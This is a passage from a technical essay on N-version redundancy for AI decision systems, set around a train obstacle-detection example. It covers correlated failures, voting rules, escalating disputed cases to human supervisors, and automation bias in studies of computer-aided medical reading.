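The best mixture of methods also depends on how the system handles disagreements between versions. Littlewood and Miller showed that, for a system that fails only when every version fails, builders should spread the methods as evenly as possible, other things being equal. For example, five versions built by three methods should follow the pattern AABBC rather than AAABC. This advice suits a design that escalates every disagreement when there are only two possible outputs, because such a design fails silently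 only when every version gives the same wrong output.

They found no comparably simple rule for a majority vote of three, and using different methods can make such a vote worse. For example, snow, dusk and glare might each account for 1% of demands. Versions built by method A always fail in snow and at dusk, those built by B at dusk and in glare, and those built by C in glare and snow. Each version fails on 2% of demands, but two of the three are wrong in every one of these conditions, so a majority vote among A, B and C fails on 3%. Because the three versions never all fail together, a voter that escalated every dispute would send all 3% to the supervisor, and none would fail silently. With the same voter, three versions built by method A would fail silently on 2%.

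### The person as an unlike version

The supervisor's error rate $h$ is not her error rate on demands in general, because the voter sends her an unrepresentative selection. Let $\theta_H(x)$ be the probability that she errs on demand $x$, and $d(x)$ the probability that the versions disagree on it. If she judges without seeing their outputs,

$$h = E[\theta_H] + \frac{\text{Cov}(\theta_H, d)}{E[d]}$$

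Her error rate on disputed demands is higher than her average if the demands that divide the versions are also hard for her. Suppose she errs on 1% of easy demands and 20% of hard ones, which is just under 2% overall. Every disputed demand in the example is hard, so $h$ is 20% and the system fails on 0.52% of demands, which is no better than a majority vote. A designer who tested her on a representative mixture might instead put $h$ at 2% and expect the system to fail on 0.09%. That would be right if she had a second camera and erred on only 2% of the hard demands.

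*Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* offers a cautious way to handle such a pair without knowing where the first member fails. It considers a system that fails only if both its software channel and its hardware-only channel fail. Engineers seldom know which demands are likely to make the software fail, but they can often estimate this for the hardware. The paper shows that an upper bound on the system's failure rate can be calculated from the software's average failure rate and how much the difficulty of demands varies for the hardware.

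The same reasoning could apply to a machine and a person who judge separately. In the worst case, the machine fails only on the demands that the person finds hardest. If the machine fails on 1% of demands, and the person errs on 20% of their hardest 1%, they fail together on at most 0.2% of all demands. Measuring the person's performance on those hardest demands would be difficult, because nobody knows in advance which they are.

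A person who sees the machine's output needs another model, because the output can change what she decides. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-Machine Diversity in the Use of Computerised Advisory Systems*, treat a reader and a computer aid as a redundant system with two unlike parts. The basic calculation for such a pair needs three probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that the aid is wrong on a case, $r_0$ the probability that the person decides wrongly when the aid is right, and $r_1$ the same probability when the aid is wrong. The pair fails on that case with probability

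$$r_0 + q(r_1 - r_0)$$

The difference $r_1 - r_0$ measures how much a bad output harms her decision. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, give the example of an operator who fails to react to danger because the computer raised no alarm.

Suppose the aid is wrong on 10% of cases, and the person errs on 10% of the cases it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Together they err on 13% of cases. If she would err on only 12% alone, the aid makes her worse. Halving the aid's error rate lowers their joint error rate to 11.5% if her behaviour doesn't change. But if she trusts the better aid more, and errs on 70% of the cases it gets wrong, the joint rate returns to 13%. These probabilities can vary from case to case, so averaging over cases adds another covariance term. The joint rate is higher if the aid tends to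 fail on the cases where its output sways her most.

The same reasoning applies if she reviews unanimous outputs to catch silent failures. In the train example, the versions agree on the right answer for 97.56% of demands and on the wrong answer for 0.04%. Even if she corrected all of those errors, she would do net harm if she also overturned more than about 1 in 2,400 of the right answers. One remedy is to let her change "clear" to "blocked" but never the reverse. She could still stop the train needlessly, but she could not turn a correct stop into a missed obstacle.

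### When a person and an AI do better than either alone

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) covers questions with two possible answers. A person and an AI each answer, and someone or something combines their answers into a final decision. The paper says there is *synergy* when final decisions are more accurate, on average, than both the person alone and the AI alone.

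Campagner and colleagues begin with four fixed rules: follow the person, follow the AI, answer "yes" only if both do, or answer "yes" if either does. They make the standard assumptions that the person and the AI are each right more than half the time, both when the true answer is "yes" and when it is "no", and that their errors are independent once the true answer is known. Eckhardt and Lee's argument gives a reason to doubt that the errors are independent. Every frame that contains a branch has the same true answer, but a branch in fog may be hard for both the person and the AI to see, which would make them more likely to fail together.

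Good fixed rules do not guarantee synergy, so Campagner and colleagues look at how the combination settles disagreements. Let $R_H$ be the share of cases in which the final decision follows the person against the AI and is right, and $W_H$ the share in which it does so and is wrong. Let $R_A$ and $W_A$ be the corresponding shares for decisions that follow the AI against the person. If the final decision always keeps an answer on which the two agree, then

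$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{final}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{AI}} = R_H - W_H$$

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{final}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{person}} = R_A - W_A$$

Synergy requires both differences to be positive. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only the first needs checking, because combined decisions that are more accurate than the AI's are also more accurate than the person's. More than half of the decisions to overrule the AI must then be right, the same test that applies when a supervisor overrules a majority of versions.

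When the final decision can differ from a shared answer, the net loss from those departures is subtracted from both differences. The equations only count cases, so they don't need the independence assumption, but they also can't predict synergy before someone has collected the data.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven sets of medical judgments. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. The last three columns of the table come from arithmetic on the published counts.

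| Task | Person right | AI right | Final decision right | Right when overruling the AI | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 46% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 41% | 12.2% | 20.1% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 39% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
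| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 49% | 4.3% | 10.3% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 59% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 79% | 6.3% | 13.0% |

Synergy appeared in three of the seven, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI helped the clinicians but would have done better without them.

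Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI can create a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting its errors. The counts fit at least as well with the explanation that clinicians ignored good advice. In the four sets without synergy, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 85% to 91% of the time, so they were not deferring too readily. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer 59% to 84% of the time, which accounted for most of the loss. With the spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, clinicians kept a wrong answer only about a fifth of the time.

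In all seven sets, the person and the AI were both wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent (last two columns), as the difficulty models suggest. In the two sets with a real AI system, the rate of joint errors was only slightly above that expected under independence for the X-rays, and about double it for the colorectal lesions. Researchers simulated the AI in the other five sets, so the overlap there may partly reflect where they placed its errors. The counts also pool clinicians of different ability and cases with different true answers, and either could affect the comparison.

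### The overlap has to be measured

A model can produce an impressive reduction in risk if its author is free to choose the overlap. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko, in *Trustworthy AI Systems from Untrustworthy Components*, compare an AI system that has two identical channels with one that has two different versions. Either channel can do the job alone. Their formulas include failures of hardware, of the checks on each channel and of the mechanism that switches between channels, but if these are about the same in both designs, the comparison reduces to

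$$\frac{\text{risk with one version}}{\text{risk with two versions}} \approx \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the share of inputs on which one version behaves unsafely or unpredictably, and $\beta_2$ is the share on which both versions do. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko set these to 0.1 and 0.02 and conclude that a second version cuts the risk fivefold.

The fivefold reduction is 0.1 divided by 0.02, and the paper gives no data for either number. If each version fails on a tenth of inputs and the failures are independent, $\beta_2$ would be 0.01 and the reduction would be tenfold. With $\beta_2$ at 0.08, the second version would cut the risk by only a fifth.

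Their shares also give every input equal weight, however often it occurs. The inputs on which both versions fail might be 2% of all possible images but 8% of the images the train encounters on a winter night. A builder therefore has to measure the overlap on a test set in which each kind of case is as common as it is in service.

In *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, Machida measures the overlap between two models' failures by dividing the number of inputs on which both fail by the number on which the better model fails. If this overlap is $\alpha$ and the better model fails with probability $f$, both fail with probability $\alpha f$, so adding the second model cuts the risk by a factor of $1/\alpha$. An overlap of 0.2 gives Kharchenko and Odarushchenko's fivefold reduction. The train example has the same overlap, since each version fails on 1% of demands and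 both fail together on 0.2%.

Machida's model also covers the arrangements of two cameras and two models described earlier. It adds a second measure, $\beta$, the probability that a model fails on the second camera's image after failing on the first. As another invented example, suppose that each model fails on 20% of images, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$. Two models that share one camera both fail in 10% of cases, and one model that processes both images fails on both in 8%. If each model has its own camera, both fail in 5.5% of cases according to his derivation. The paper's final, simplified formula would give 6% because it contains an algebraic slip.

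Difficulty is hard to measure because estimating it for even one demand requires many separately built versions, which real projects don't have. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the difficulty model essentially conceptual for this reason. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen measured difficulty empirically in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, but a builder with three versions cannot do the same.

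What the builder can measure is how often the existing versions fail together. For two of them, A and B, Littlewood and colleagues give

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P_A P_B + \text{Cov}(\Omega_A, \Omega_B)$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the versions' failure rates, and $\Omega_A$ and $\Omega_B$ equal 1 on a demand where the version fails and 0 elsewhere. This looks like Littlewood and Miller's formula, but it describes two particular versions and not the average of all those that two methods could produce. Two versions that each fail on 1% of demands might fail together on none of them or on the full 1%.

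A particular system can differ greatly from the average. Littlewood and colleagues note that groups of three of Knight and Leveson's programs, using majority voting, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Adding a second version can also improve the failure rate that a builder can claim with high confidence by more than it improves the average rate. Littlewood and colleagues imagine a process whose single versions fail on 1 demand in 1,000 on average, although a builder can be 99% confident only that a given version fails on no more than 1 in 100. Pairs of versions from the same process fail on 1 in 2,000 on average, half the single-version rate, but the builder can be 99% confident that a given pair fails on no more than 1 in 1,000, a tenfold improvement. This would happen if the better versions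 all shared a few faults and the worse ones had extra faults that rarely coincided, so that the second version mainly protected against the first being unusually bad.

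## Comparing outputs, voting and deciding what to escalate

The failure calculations assumed that the voter can always tell whether two versions agree. Checking agreement is easy when each version outputs "clear" or "blocked", but two correct versions can differ when they output distances, object outlines or sentences. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* notes that conventional redundant systems require results to match bit for bit and treat any mismatch as an error, whereas many AI outputs have to be compared by meaning.

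If the comparison is too strict, the voter sends cases to the arbiter when nothing is wrong, and if it is too loose, the voter treats real disagreements as agreement.

### When two outputs count as the same

Voters usually compare numbers using a tolerance band. Suppose three versions estimate the distance to an object as 210, 214 and 218 metres, and the voter accepts differences of up to 5 metres. The estimate of 214 matches both others, but 210 and 218 do not match each other. The voter reports a dispute if every pair must match, but agreement on 214 if every estimate only has to lie within 5 metres of the median, so the designer has to specify which rule applies. The band should be wide enough that estimates from correct versions rarely fall outside it, but narrower than any difference that would change what the train should do.

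For objects in an image, the usual measure is *intersection over union*. Each version draws a box around the object, and the voter divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The result is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a fraction $s$ of its width, the overlap is

$$\frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

A threshold of 0.8 therefore allows a shift of one-ninth of the width. That is 20 pixels for a nearby person 180 pixels wide in the image, but only 2 pixels for a distant person 18 pixels wide. With a fixed threshold, harmless differences will cause more disputes about distant objects, which are the most important for a train to detect early.

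Text is even harder to compare, because differently worded statements can call for the same action, as "Branch on the line, brake now" and "Obstruction ahead: stop" do. The simplest solution is to make each version fill in fixed fields, such as the action and the type of object, and compare those. If the versions must write freely, the voter can test whether each statement implies the other. "Stop the train" and "stop the train if the signal is red" fail this test, because the second does not imply the first. In practice the test usually needs another language model, and if that model wrongly reports a match, it can hide a disagreement and cause a silent failure.

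### The consistent comparison problem

A tolerance band cannot help if the versions turn numbers into decisions before the voter receives them. Suppose the train should brake for any object less than 400 metres away. One version calculates 399.9999 metres and another 400.0001 because they did the same arithmetic in a different order and rounded at different points. The difference is meaningless, but the first version outputs "brake" and the second outputs "continue".

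Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that nobody can guarantee consistent results when versions compare numbers of limited precision. The voter may therefore receive conflicting outputs even when no version is faulty. Rounding does not remove the problem, because two nearly equal values can round differently. To the nearest metre, 399.4999 becomes 399 and 399.5001 becomes 400.

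One remedy is to have each version output the distance itself, so that the voter can take the median and apply the 400-metre limit once. Every version must then calculate a distance, which limits how differently the versions can work. Another remedy is to add a third output, "near the limit", for any distance within half a metre of 400 metres, which the voter counts as a match for either "brake" or "continue". Two versions whose distances differ by a tiny fraction of a metre can then never output "brake" and "continue" on the same frame.

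The same problem arises with learned models whenever a cut-off turns a probability into a label. With a cut-off of 0.5, probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 produce opposite labels.

### Four voting rules

Once the voter can compare outputs, it needs a rule for combining them. Besides majority voting and unanimity, which the earlier examples used, there are two common alternatives:

- Under *weighted voting*, each version has a fixed weight, usually based on past performance, and the label with the greatest total weight wins.
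- Under *confidence-based voting*, also called soft voting, the voter adds up the probabilities that the versions give to each label, and the highest total wins.

Suppose the train's versions now choose between "clear", "debris" and "person", and give these probabilities for one frame:

| Version | Weight | Clear | Debris | Person | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Clear |
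| B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | Clear |
| C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Person |

The majority vote is "clear", so the train carries on. Under a unanimity rule there is no answer because the versions disagree, so the brakes come on and the frame goes to the supervisor. The weighted vote is "person", by 0.55 to 0.45. The confidence-based vote is "debris", which no version chose, because its confidence total is 1.27, compared with 1.03 for "clear" and 0.70 for "person".

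A majority vote depends on the versions being equally good, a weighted vote on past performance being a guide to this frame, and a confidence-based vote on the models' probabilities being accurate. The weighted vote also provides no redundancy here, because version C holds more than half the total weight and so decides every result, whatever the other two versions output.

### Traffic signs under attack

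In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), Gao, Wen and Machida compared these kinds of rule on German traffic signs. They trained three neural networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) on the same images. They then graded every confusion between two signs as harmless (0), minor (1) or severe (10). For example, reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h is severe.

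A network's risk $\rho$ is its average score per image, and its weight is inversely proportional to that risk:

$$w_i = \frac{1/\rho_i}{\sum_j 1/\rho_j}$$

The team used half of the 12,630 test images to set the weights and the other half to test the voting rules. It also attacked the test images with projected gradient descent, which makes many small changes to an image, each chosen to push a model towards an error. The last rule in the table multiplies each network's probabilities by that network's weight, then adds the results.

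| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Accuracy under attack | Severe errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.3% | 33 | 46.9% | 539 |
| Majority | 97.9% | 16 | 61.7% | 338 |
| Weighted | 98.2% | 16 | 60.7% | 62 |
| Confidence-based | 98.3% | 15 | 61.9% | 66 |
| Weighted confidence | 98.4% | 14 | 62.2% | 48 |

Under attack, all four voting rules were about equally accurate, but the majority vote made seven times as many severe errors as the weighted confidence vote, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown. Part of the gap may exist because the majority system used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed, although AlexNet was the weakest of them. A voting system with a human supervisor would have escalated those images.

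The experiment does not show that the group withstands attack better than its best member. The team initially calculated EfficientNetB0's share of the weight as 0.573, enough to decide every weighted vote. The weighted system's results match EfficientNetB0's exactly on the unattacked images in the table. Under attack, however, EfficientNetB0 alone scored 55.5% and the weighted system 60.7%, so the two tests seem to have used different attacked images. That leaves AlexNet as the only fair comparison. Every voting rule was wrong on more than a third of the attacked images, so a better rule cannot replace versions that resist the attack.

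A weaker attack, which changes each image in a single step, lowered the accuracy of the voting systems by less than half a percentage point.

### Finding the track with three networks

An obstacle detector on a train first has to identify the train's own track in the image. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes three networks that a team at HTW Berlin used for this task, each labelling every pixel as track or background. The team tested them on 2,328 images from a railway line in Norway and scored them by how much the predicted track overlapped with the track people had marked.

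The team compared two rules. One of them, *maximum confidence voting*, uses the whole output of whichever network is most confident. It selected the best of the three outputs for 57% of images and the worst for just over 10%. In one tunnel image, a network was completely confident that there was no track, so the rule selected its output over those of the other two networks, which had found part of the track.

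*Pixel majority voting* labels a pixel as track if at least two of the three networks do. It beat the best single network on 32% of images and the middle-ranked one on almost 85%. It did worse than the worst network on only 13 images, and never by more than 0.01. Because the networks tended to make mistakes in different parts of the image, two of them could often correct the third.

The team also used disagreement to correct the system's confidence. It calculated the overlap between each pair of networks and multiplied the confidence of the combined output by the average of the three overlaps. Suppose the combined confidence is 0.95. If every pair overlaps by 0.9, the adjusted confidence is 0.86. If one network finds nothing and the other two overlap by 0.9, the average overlap is 0.3 and the adjusted confidence falls to 0.29. The train would slow down or stop if the adjusted confidence fell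 below 0.56. The adjusted figures tracked the real quality of the output better than the networks' own confidence did, and usually erred on the cautious side.

The threshold has a weaker basis. The team plotted the average quality of the accepted outputs and the share of images accepted against the threshold, and chose the point where the two curves crossed. That point does not depend on how much worse a missed track is than a needless stop. The team also set the threshold on the same images it used for testing, most of which showed simple scenes.

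### Running the third version only when needed

An N-version system does not have to run every version on every case. *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems* (Afrin and Machida, 2024) compares ordinary majority voting with a design based on recovery blocks, which runs two fast networks first and calls a slower vision transformer only if they disagree. In one variant, the transformer's answer is final, while in the other, the system takes a majority of all three answers and gives no output if they all differ.

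The second form always gives the same output as an ordinary majority vote, because two networks that agree are already a majority, but it takes less time. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, the best combination took 11.3 milliseconds per image instead of 19.2. Letting the transformer decide alone was less reliable, at 91.7% compared with 93.4%.

The voting system scored higher than the transformer alone, which scored 91.8%, but it gave no output for 3.9% of images. Afrin and Machida define reliability as the share of all images that a system labels correctly, yet one of their four-version systems has a reliability of 95.5% and gives no output for 11% of images. These add up to more than 100%, so the reliability figures must leave out the unanswered images.

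On that reading, the three-version system was right on 89.7% of all images, wrong on 6.4% and gave no answer on the rest, while the transformer was right on 91.8% and wrong on 8.2%. Voting reduced wrong answers by leaving some images unanswered, so whether it is a gain depends on what happens to those images. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with 10 classes, the best three-version vote did not beat the transformer.

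### When the voter gives no answer

A driving simulation from the same year shows how much the default matters. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues used three sizes of one object detector and made faulty copies by randomly altering their internal parameters. The voter counted two detections as the same if their labels matched and their boxes overlapped by more than 0.8. Without enough agreement, the voter gave no output and the car kept its current speed and course.

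| Detectors running | Runs with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 |
| One faulty | 9 |
| One healthy, one faulty | 6 or 7 |
| Two healthy, one faulty | 0 |
| One healthy, two faulty | 5 to 7 |

With three detectors, two healthy ones outvoted a faulty one every time. With two, the voter could detect a disagreement but not resolve it, and the car often drove into the vehicle in front. The first collision came at about frame 65 on average, earlier than with a faulty detector alone (frames 89 to 119). A default that slowed the car would probably have prevented many of these collisions. The simulation covered one short route, and random damage is unlikely to make two detectors fail in the same way, so the results provide little evidence about learned mistakes that detectors share.

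### The cost rule for escalation

Once there is a safe default, the designer can work out which cases are worth a person's time. For a given case, let $p$ be the probability that the voter's output is wrong, $h$ the probability that the arbiter would decide wrongly, $L$ the cost of a wrong decision and $r$ the cost of a review, including any delay. Accepting the voter's output has an expected cost of $pL$, and escalating has an expected cost of $r + hL$. The voter should therefore escalate when

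$$pL > r + hL, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p - h > \frac{r}{L}$$

If reviews cost nothing, escalating a case is worthwhile whenever the reviewer errs less often than the voter, which is the 20% break-even in the earlier train example. If a review costs £2 and a wrong decision costs £1,000, her error rate must be at least 0.2 percentage points lower than the voter's. A disputed case on which the voter is wrong 20% of the time and she is wrong 10% of the time is worth escalating, because review cuts the expected cost from £200 to £102. If the vote is unanimous and has a 0.04% chance of being wrong, even a perfect review would save only 40p in expected losses, so the case isn't worth escalating.

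The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a missed obstacle carries a loss of 100,000 units, a needless stop 100 and a review 2. Suppose also that the supervisor misses 20% of obstacles and stops the train 5% of the time when the track is clear.

If the majority output is "clear" and has a 1% chance of being wrong, accepting it has an expected loss of 1,000. Escalating has an expected loss of about 207, made up of 2 for the review, 200 for obstacles the reviewer misses and about 5 for needless stops, so the voter should escalate.

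If the majority output is "blocked" and has a 50% chance of being wrong, leaving the train stopped costs 50 on average. Escalating to the supervisor costs more than 10,000, because she will sometimes release the brakes in front of a real obstacle. With these costs, she should be allowed to release them only if she misses fewer than about 1 obstacle in 1,100. A stop costs more the longer it lasts, so she will eventually have to release the train, but she can wait for better evidence first.

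### Checking the rule against capacity

The cost rule treats each case separately, so it can escalate more cases than people can review. A system that makes 40,000 decisions a day, of which 1.5% are disputed, produces 600 reviews a day. At two minutes each, they take 20 person-hours.

One person on duty at all times provides 24 hours of review time a day, which is enough for an average day's reviews. But if cases arrive at random, averaging 25 an hour, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of five minutes before a review starts. With two people on duty, the average wait drops below half a minute. Disputes also tend to cluster. If snow triples the rate to 4.5%, the day's reviews take 60 person-hours.

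When there are more cases than reviewers can handle, they should review those with the largest expected saving, $(p-h)L - r$, rather than simply the oldest. The safe default stays in force for the rest. If the default is costly or safe only for a short time, the operator needs more reviewers or fewer decisions.

### Learning to defer

The cost rule needs values of $p$ and $h$ for each case, which *learning to defer* can estimate from data. Developers collect past cases with the correct answer, the model's answer and a person's answer. They then train an orchestrator like the one in Learn to Abstain, penalising it for the errors of whichever decision maker it chooses, plus the cost of asking a person.

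Learning to defer differs from escalating whenever the model's confidence is low. Suppose that in fog the model has low confidence and is right on 70% of frames, while the supervisor, who sees the same image, is right on 65%. A confidence threshold would send her these frames, but a system that had learned to defer would not, because she is less accurate on them. If she is more reliable than the model near maintenance sites, the second system would send her those frames even when the model's confidence is high.

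The method needs many examples of people's decisions, ideally from the people who will review the outputs. It can also go out of date, because a new supervisor or a longer shift changes $h$ without changing the image.

### A threshold with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) describes a method for using language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer. The method guarantees how often the judgments it accepts will agree with people's. If a model's confidence is below a threshold, the system passes the case to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, it gives no judgment.

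They found that the models' own confidence was too high, so they measured it another way. They asked a model for its judgment five times, each time with examples of a different person's past preferences, and averaged the probabilities. Confidence is low when these *simulated annotators* disagree. They are effectively versions made by giving one model different instructions, which share many mistakes. The method allows for this by comparing the model's judgments with real human answers on a separate calibration set:

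1. Choose the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, $\delta$.
2. Start with a very high confidence threshold, and count how often the model disagrees with people on the calibration cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate that allows for the small sample.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and keep the last value before the limit rises above $\alpha$.

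Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10% and 200 calibration cases lie above the threshold. With 12 disagreements, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 15, the observed rate is 7.5% but the limit is about 10.5%, so it fails.

Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using three models, 500 calibration cases and a target of 90% agreement. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system met the target in 90.8% of runs, in line with the guaranteed 90%. It judged 55.7% of cases, and a person would have to judge the rest. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every case. When it judged only cases where its stated confidence was at least 90%, it judged 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of runs.

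The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so a threshold set using summer data might not hold in snow. It applies to accepted cases on average, so agreement could be much lower for a rare type of case. The agreement is with the majority of human annotators, who may be wrong.

The method also relies on disagreement falling as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this does not always hold, including on 500 extra examples they tested with GPT-4. They propose training a small network to rank cases where the model agrees with people above cases where it doesn't, and report that this met the target more often. In theory, testing the thresholds in a fixed order should keep the guarantee valid even if the ranking is poor, but a poor ranking may stop the search early and leave far more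 cases to people.

The same procedure could set the level of agreement a voter requires before it acts alone. Engineers would also find silent failures during calibration, because they would compare agreed outputs with the right answers. But 10% is far too high a failure rate for a train. Engineers would need about 30,000 labelled cases with no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 accepted outputs are wrong.

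### Triggers other than disagreement

Disagreement can't reveal a silent failure under any voting rule, so other triggers have to escalate some of the cases on which the versions agree.

The simplest way to check agreed cases is a random audit. In the system with 40,000 decisions a day, the versions agree on 39,400. Auditing 1% of these takes about 13 more person-hours a day. If 1 agreed case in 1,000 is wrong, the audits will find about 12 silent failures in a month and miss nearly 1,200. They therefore offer little direct protection, but they measure how often the versions agree on a wrong answer. The cost rule depends on this rate, which can't be estimated from the record of disputes. If a month of audits found no errors, we could be 95% confident that the silent failure rate was below about 1 in 4,000.

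A *novelty test* escalates inputs that differ from the training data, even if the versions agree. Three models trained without examples of motorcycles may all misjudge a motorcycle in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The test will not catch mistakes on familiar inputs, such as the debris that someone wrongly labelled as harmless in the training data. It can also send the supervisor too many unusual but harmless scenes, like the first frost of the year.

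A *criticality test* estimates how much harm a wrong decision would do. *Combining AI Control Systems and Human Decision Support via Robustness and Criticality* (2024) proposes letting an AI system act alone in safe situations and calling on a human co-decider in critical ones. In the cost rule, $L$ then varies from case to case. If an error on the earlier unanimous case would cost £1 million, perhaps because the train is about to enter a crowded station, the expected loss rises from 40p to £400 and a careful review is worthwhile. The train would have to approach slowly enough for the supervisor to answer in time.

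## Designing the human arbiter's work

The failure calculations and the cost rule both depend on $h$, the probability that the arbiter decides a disputed case wrongly. Designers influence $h$ through what they show her, how long they give her to decide, and what other work they assign her during her shift. If they design the job badly, she may repeat the machines' mistakes.

### Cancers that a computer aid left unmarked

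In breast screening, film readers examine X-ray images and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. R2 ImageChecker, a computer aid from around 2000, marked areas that might contain an abnormality. In a British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, the marks made no significant difference to the readers' average accuracy. But the aid missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

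Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They gave 20 of the trial's readers 60 new cases, 30 of which contained cancer. The aid had missed 20 of these cancers, putting no marks on nine cases and marking only the wrong areas on 11. The readers recalled 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were just hard, the team showed them to 19 other readers without the aid's output, and these readers recalled 68%.

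| Cases | Right with the aid | Right without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers, marked in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% |

After consulting six experienced readers, the team concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six cancers, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it.

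Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or may have noticed something suspicious and taken the missing mark as reassurance. The aid marked so much normal tissue that a missing mark could seem more informative than a mark.

The team had not planned the second study, so it could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the aid recalled fewer cases of every kind, including correctly marked cancers, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The gap was widest for unmarked cancers, as automation bias would predict, but a general reluctance would also affect doubtful cases like these most.

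The original trial's average may have hidden similar effects. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports that a later analysis of the trial found both helpful and harmful effects, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

On the train, a unanimous "clear" resembles an unmarked image, so a supervisor who checks frames on which the versions agree for silent failures may miss a branch she would have seen if she hadn't been shown their outputs.

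### Advice from several AIs that disagree

An arbiter usually faces conflicting advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment on the number of AI advisers, with 260 crowdworkers. Each worker judged 50 cases on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each case, they gave an answer, saw the answers and explanations of one, three or five AI models, and could then change their own. Every model was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

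People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (a median of 68% against 64%), but not significantly so on reoffending. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one on any task. With three advisers, people's willingness to change their answer depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed:

| Task | Kept a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept it when two were wrong | Switched to the right answer when all three AIs were right | Switched when two were right |
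|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but also less likely to accept good advice. Their confidence rose when the AIs were unanimous and fell when the AIs disagreed. When five AIs split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

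It can be reasonable to follow a unanimous panel, because models are usually right more often when they all agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when agreement does not make an AI more likely to be right. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from one AI, which combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. They chose cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. When people could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the AI more often. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

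People in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment did respond to disagreement. The results may differ because Mishra and colleagues' participants still received a single overall recommendation from the AI. If so, telling the train's supervisor that the versions disagree may have little effect while her screen also shows a recommended answer.

The experiments show how advice can sway people, but neither tested expert arbiters under operational time limits, so their results cannot be used to set a value of $h$ for a trained supervisor.

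### Rare errors, short deadlines and lost practice

People who rarely see a machine fail may not notice when it gets worse. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study knew from the earlier trial that the aid was sensitive, and nobody told them that it had missed two-thirds of the cancers in the new set. Of the 10 who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had become more useful.

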